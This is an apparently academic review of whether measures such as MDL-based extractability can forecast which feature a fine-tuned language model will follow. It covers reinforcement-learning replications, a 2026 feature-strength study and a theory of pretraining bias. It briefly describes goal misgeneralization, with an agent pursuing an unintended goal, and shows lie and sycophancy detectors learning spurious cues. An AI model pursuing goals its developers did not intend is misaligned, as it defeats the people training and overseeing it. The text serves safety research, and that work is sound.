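H is the average number of bits the learner needs to encode a new label. I(N) can be negative, because a learner with wrong expectations does worse by using the representation. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but a learner expects them to match two times out of three. Predicting one coin from the other then takes about 1.085 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit if the learner ignores the other coin. Pimentel and Cotterell found the same effect in BERT. With very little data, using its representations made predictions worse than ignoring them.

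Their argument supports treating ease of extraction as how much can be learned from limited data, which is also the idea behind MDL. The online code in effect adds up the second term of the equation as N grows. But a single total doesn't show whether a feature is hard to extract at first and easy later, while a plot of I(N) against N would.

MDL can also depend on the type of classifier used as the probe. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, proposed scoring each representation with the probe that suits it best. Their score is the Bayesian model evidence, the probability that a representation and a probe together assign to the observed labels, averaged over the parameter values considered plausible before training. The score is low if the probe is too simple to fit the labels, or so flexible that it spreads its probability over many possible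 labellings. Across 28 tasks, the best probe varied with the task and the representation. fastText, an older set of word vectors that ignores context, scored better than BERT for detecting tense.

Immer and colleagues noted that their method, unlike the 2021 paper's, requires no assumption about which features are spurious. But this also makes it less suited to the 2021 paper's question, because one score for a whole task does not show which of two features a model will follow. A researcher could compute the evidence for each feature separately, but the result might not differ much in principle from MDL, which Immer and colleagues describe as equivalent to model evidence for probabilistic models. They mainly object to using one fixed probe for every representation.

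Voita and Titov had tested how much the choice of probe matters by trying ten probe designs on the lowest layer of ELMo. Accuracy wrongly favoured random tags over real parts of speech with eight of the designs, while MDL favoured the real ones with all ten. Across five random seeds, the ranking of ELMo's two upper layers sometimes changed under accuracy but not under MDL. Voita and Titov also computed MDL in a second way, in which Alice sends a compressed version of the classifier along with the labels, and the results agreed.

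This is good evidence that MDL is more stable than accuracy when the probe's design is arbitrary. It does not answer Whitney and colleagues' objection, because Voita and Titov did not vary dataset size in these tests. They also used frozen representations and about 950,000 training labels, so the stability may not carry over to whole networks trained on small sets of template sentences.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argued that flawed test data explain much of accuracy's poor record as a probing measure. They examined 17 probing datasets and found that many test items also appeared in the training data. In one part-of-speech dataset, a probe could get 98% of the test items right by memorising the training data. After they removed the repeated items, a linear probe scored 82% on the rest with pre-trained BERT and only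 17% with a randomly initialised BERT. Most of the other datasets also showed a clear difference, but a few showed little or none.

They concluded that MDL may be unnecessary for large probing datasets, but said they were not criticising it in general. Their result removes one reason for using MDL, the failure of accuracy to separate trained representations from random ones. Lovering and colleagues had another reason, which is that a probe might detect almost perfectly both whether a sentence contains "dog" and whether "dog" is the subject of "run", although the second is harder to learn. Accuracy cannot rank two features that a probe detects equally well, even with cleaner test data.

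### Problems in the 2021 procedure

The way Lovering and colleagues applied MDL raises further problems. The points below are inferences from their description of the procedure, not objections from the critics above.

Because Lovering and colleagues updated the whole network when computing MDL, their correlations show that how quickly a model learns each feature alone predicts which one it follows when the two occur together. This is still a real prediction, since learning a feature alone is a different task from choosing between two. The correlations give weaker support to the conclusion that probes measure a representation's inductive bias, because the experiment did not use probes in the usual sense. Updating the whole network also makes forecasting take more compute, since it requires training the full model repeatedly on data labelled for each feature. Frozen probes would take less,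 but later experiments measured a gap between them and fine-tuned models.

Overfitting inflated two of the synthetic scores. "Two adjacent numbers are equal" scored 242 kilobits and "the first number equals the last" scored 398, although a true minimum could not exceed the 200 kilobits of the uncompressed labels. Capping both scores at 200 would put both ratios at about 0.002, so these targets would still be far harder to extract than the spurious feature. But the cap would also erase the difference between them, so there is little basis for ranking one as harder than the other. A network that overfits in the MDL runs may also overfit in fine-tuning. In that case an inflated score could still predict errors, but for a reason that has little to do with what the representations encode.

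The language experiment is close to circular. MDL(t) came from separating "both" examples from s-only ones, the same distinction that the model learns from s-only examples in the fine-tuning data. The predictor is how hard this distinction is to learn, and the outcome is how common s-only examples must be before the model learns it. Some correlation between the two is expected even if extractability has no special role in how models choose between features. The check against a more direct method on synthetic data suggests that the estimate is reasonable, but does not make it independent of the outcome.

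This could explain much of the final result for T5, where MDL(t) alone predicted performance better than the ratio did, but it poorly explains the earlier results for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, where MDL(s) was a much stronger predictor than MDL(t). Lovering and colleagues computed MDL(s) by separating s-only examples from "neither" examples. Both have the label 0 in the fine-tuning task, so adding s-only examples does not teach a model to tell them apart.

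The runs with no s-only training examples are the least vulnerable to this problem. In these runs, fine-tuning did not teach the models the distinction used to measure MDL(t), but they still tended to follow the target when it was easier to extract. Extractability therefore predicted how the models would treat s-only examples, which they had not seen during fine-tuning.

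## Tests on reinforcement learning and safety-relevant features

Forecasts like this would be useful in AI safety, where training data often fit both the rule developers intend and one they do not. For example, an agent trained in a game full of monsters may learn to collect shields and keep collecting them where there are no monsters. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Developers cannot detect the problem from training scores if both goals earn the same score. If a measurement made before training could predict which goal the model will learn, developers could change the data first.

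### A replication with reinforcement learning

Developers also fine-tune models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces text and receives a numerical reward for it. Diogo Cruz and colleagues repeated the 2021 experiment with rewards instead of labels in their 2023 workshop paper, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*.

GPT-2 had to continue prompts based on film reviews. It earned a high reward for positive text if the prompt had the target feature and for negative text if it did not. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The target feature was a rating above six, and the spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating. The researchers started from a version of GPT-2 already fine-tuned on film reviews because the original tends to write positive text and this version did not.

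A second model, trained to judge sentiment, supplied the reward:

R(x, y) = M(x + y) if the prompt has the target feature

R(x, y) = −M(x + y) if it does not

Here x is the prompt, y is GPT-2's continuation, and M is a score for how positive the two are together. The researchers measured MDL as in the 2021 paper and again left t-only examples out of training.

When training included no s-only prompts, GPT-2 got higher rewards on s-only and t-only test prompts in tasks where the target was relatively easy to extract. When the target was harder to extract, the model needed more s-only prompts in training to do well on s-only test prompts. With the easiest targets, it did well on those test prompts at every s-only training rate. It needed a rate of 0.01 in a task based on the words "film" and "movie", 0.05 in the rating task and 0.5 in a task based on counting spaces.

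The last of these figures is doubtful evidence that GPT-2 had learned to rely on the target. At an s-only rate of 0.5, half the training prompts are s-only, a quarter are "both" and a quarter are "neither". A model that always writes negative text is therefore right on 75% of the training prompts and on every s-only test prompt, without using either feature. GPT-2 may have done this, since its reward on "both" prompts in the space-counting task fell sharply when the s-only rate was high. Cruz and colleagues suggested this explanation themselves.

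On t-only prompts, where the target appears alone, reward rose with the s-only rate in the rating task, but in most other tasks s-only examples did not teach GPT-2 how to respond. It may have learned a separate response to each kind of training prompt instead of one rule for all of them. Jha and colleagues had found a similar gap in their small networks in 2020.

The researchers also discarded runs in which GPT-2 earned little reward on "neither" prompts, because they judged that training had failed. Discarding these runs hides how often reinforcement learning failed, and it keeps models that always write negative text while removing those that always write positive text. It does not directly favour the hypothesis, since both features give the right answer on those prompts. The experiments covered only a few tasks, each with one spurious feature. A larger version of GPT-2 gave similar results,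 but it too is tiny by current standards. The replication shows that the bias reported in 2021 can also occur under reinforcement learning, but it gives little evidence of how well extractability would predict the behaviour of a modern model with many features available.

### Rating features by their contests

A 2026 study of "feature strength" covered many more features, including several that matter for safety. It is a parallel test rather than a replication, and it does not use MDL. Its review of related work discusses Hermann and Lampinen's experiments and the distinction between predictivity and availability, but does not name the 2021 paper.

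The study used 37 features, ranging from the language of a passage to whether it contains a lie. Each contest paired two of them. In one, every passage in the first class was code with Spanish text and every passage in the second was English prose, so a classifier could separate the classes by language or by the presence of code. The author fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on these passages and then tested it on English code and Spanish prose, which it classified by language. This setup is like the 2021 runs with no s-only examples, except that neither feature is the correct one.

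The 37 features make 666 pairs, and the author could build passages for 663 of them. Each pair gave two contests because its features can go together in two ways. For example, Spanish can go with code and English with prose, or English with code and Spanish with prose. That made 1,326 contests for each type of classifier.

The ratings work like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. The margin D(A, B) is the log-odds that the classifier follows feature A and not feature B, averaged over the two kinds of test passage. A least-squares fit then gives each feature a strength s such that

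D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B

For example, if features A, B and C had strengths of 9, 5 and 2, then A should beat B by 4, B should beat C by 3 and A should beat C by 7. A margin of 4 means odds of about 55 to 1.

To test the ratings, the author refitted them with one pair left out and predicted the result for that pair. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuned models and 96.5% with linear probes, which the author trained on the original model's representations, averaged over each passage. Differences in passage length predicted the winner only 53% of the time, and differences in vocabulary about 67%. With fine-tuning, when A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C 98.4% of the time.

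So feature reliance is highly predictable in this setting, but the ratings come from the results of other training runs, unlike the kind of forecast that the 2021 paper proposed. A developer could not rate a new feature without first training models on contests that include it. That training might still be manageable if small models could stand in for large ones. In a comparison on 100 pairs, the fine-tuning ranking from Qwen3-1.7B correlated at 0.82 to 0.92 with those from four other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

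The author thought it more likely than not that at least one of the study's conclusions was wrong, but gave the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right. An AI coding assistant and an automated research scaffold developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran most of the experiments, and the author did not review the code in detail. Language models also wrote most of the passages and checked whether each had the intended features. The author only spot-checked this work and considered it the biggest concern.

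### Predicting strength from representations

The study also included a measure that needs no fine-tuning: how far a feature shifts the model's representations on average. This predicted what the probes would do very well, for a reason that simple algebra makes clear. Let a be the average difference in representation between passages with and without feature A, and b the same for feature B. If one class has both features and the other has neither, a simple probe separates them along the direction a + b. Its score for a passage with A but not B, measured from the midpoint between the classes, is then

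(a + b) · (a − b)/2 = (|a|² − |b|²)/2

The score is positive if a is longer than b, so the probe follows whichever feature shifts the representations more. Hermann and colleagues' amplification experiments gave a similar result for scale in the input rather than in the representations. This makes the probes' 96.5% less surprising.

Fine-tuned models were harder to predict. The correlation between probe strength and fine-tuning strength was only 0.63 across the 37 features, down from 0.87 across an earlier set of 21. The author had since added more safety-relevant features and more triggers, such as a random string inserted once. A single string hardly changes a representation averaged over a whole passage, but a fine-tuned model can learn to detect it.

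The correlation between the shift in representations and fine-tuning strength also depended heavily on where the author measured the shift. It was 0.63 for the shift averaged over the passage and 0.85 for the shift at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. This is good evidence for the general idea that a model's representations before fine-tuning help predict which feature it will follow. It is also a reason not to use frozen probes as an easier substitute for the 2021 procedure.

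Other results show why no measurement of the passages' representations could predict feature reliance on its own. When the prompt named the feature the classifier was supposed to use, the fine-tuned model usually moved towards that feature, although the passage's representations barely changed. The outcome could also depend on how the features were paired, which a single strength for each feature cannot explain. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned to classify by mood, while one trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned to classify by confidence.

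Results were unpredictable for a different reason when two features had similar strengths. About 40% of these fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every passage, and training again on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model relied on.

### Safety-relevant features

Lying, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest features in the study. Language and leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits, were among the strongest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore learn to detect something else that happened to accompany the lies in its training data.

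In one test that pitted lying against emotional tone, the classifier learned to separate emotional passages containing lies from flat, truthful ones. The author then tested it on a flat passage in which every sentence was false, including the claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. The classifier grouped this passage with the flat, truthful ones, with odds of about 270 to 1.

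Exaggerating the losing feature changed the winner only when the contest was close. The author did this in 380 pairs, for instance by turning every sentence into an obvious lie. It moved fine-tuned models towards the feature by an average of 3.7 on the log-odds scale and reversed 58% of the near-ties. Decisive contests, which had margins of 10 to 30, kept the same winner. The probes moved by only about 0.22, and just one of their 663 contests changed winner.

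The safety-relevant features may be less of a problem in larger models. All of them grew stronger under fine-tuning in Qwen3.6-27B, although the improvement was large only for harmful advice. Naming the intended feature in the prompt also worked for lying at that size.

Goal misgeneralization concerns behaviour, but most of these contests used classifiers. The author also ran some tests of behaviour with the earlier set of 21 features, such as training a model to write cheerfully in response to one class and gloomily in response to the other. When two features differed clearly in strength, the behaviour always followed the same feature as the classifier. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, gave nearly the same results as ordinary fine-tuning. The study did not include reinforcement learning.

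### The number of counterexamples

The study's results on counterexamples raise a question about the s-only rate. The author added passages where the two features conflicted and labelled them according to the weaker one. The number of these passages in the training data mattered, rather than their proportion.

The 2021 experiments could not easily have revealed this. Within each experiment, the researchers kept the size of the dataset roughly constant, so the number and the share of s-only examples rose together. But an s-only rate of 1% meant 2,000 examples in the synthetic experiment and only about 20 in the language experiment. If the number matters rather than the share, a threshold such as 1% would not carry over to a dataset of a different size. The two studies are not exactly comparable, because the counterexamples in the 2026 study came from both kinds of conflicting passage, whereas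 Lovering and colleagues used only s-only examples.

Another experiment in the study was closer to the 2021 design. The author added all the training passages of one conflicting kind, labelled by the weaker feature, and tested the classifier on the other kind. This is like training on "both", "neither" and s-only examples and testing on t-only ones. The extra passages moved nearly every pair towards the weaker feature, by 10 to 20 on the log-odds scale, but the classifier was correct on the unseen kind in only 69% of cases. It consistently failed when the difference in strength was more than about 12.7, and most of the failures involved lying and other safety-relevant features.

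That agrees with the mixed t-only results in Cruz and colleagues' experiments. Counterexamples can stop a model from making a particular mistake without teaching it the intended rule, and this seems most likely when the intended feature is weak. A developer who tests only on the kind of counterexample used in training would not notice that the model hadn't learned the rule.

### A theory of what pre-training passes on

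None of these experiments explains why pre-training makes a model favour one feature over another. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives an explanation for a very simple type of network. Its review of related work does not mention the 2021 paper, so this too is parallel work.

In a diagonal linear network, each input feature has its own pathway through two layers, and the weights along that pathway determine the feature's coefficient in the output. The researchers pre-train the network on one task, reset its second layer and fine-tune it on another task until it fits the data exactly. Many sets of coefficients may fit. The network ends up with the set that has the lowest total cost, and the cost of using a feature depends on a quantity k:

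√k = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)) + γ²

Here β is the feature's coefficient after pre-training, c is the overall scale of the initial weights, and γ is the scale to which the researchers reset the second layer. The value of λ ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when the first layer's initial weights are larger relative to the second layer's. A larger k makes a feature easier to use, so fine-tuning favours features that the network used in pre-training.

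When two features are identical throughout the fine-tuning data, minimising the penalty in the formula divides the weight between them exactly in proportion to √k. Suppose c is 0.1 and both λ and γ are 0. A feature with a coefficient of 1 after pre-training has a √k of about 2.21, while one that pre-training did not use has a √k of 0.4. The first feature gets about 85% of the weight, although both fit the fine-tuning data equally well.

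This preference also depends on how the network was initialised. If λ is −1 and γ is above zero, the term containing β disappears and the two features share the weight equally. But λ has no effect on the function the network learns in pre-training. Two pre-trained networks can therefore behave identically and still learn different rules from the same fine-tuning data, so predicting which rule a model will learn requires examining its internals as well as its behaviour.

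The theory's predictor is how much pre-training used a feature, which is related to extractability but not the same. Every feature in a diagonal linear network is a separate input, so there is nothing to extract in Lovering and colleagues' sense. Anguita and colleagues found that the initial scale of the weights also affected fine-tuning in image classifiers and in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, but they did not test the theory on pre-trained language models.
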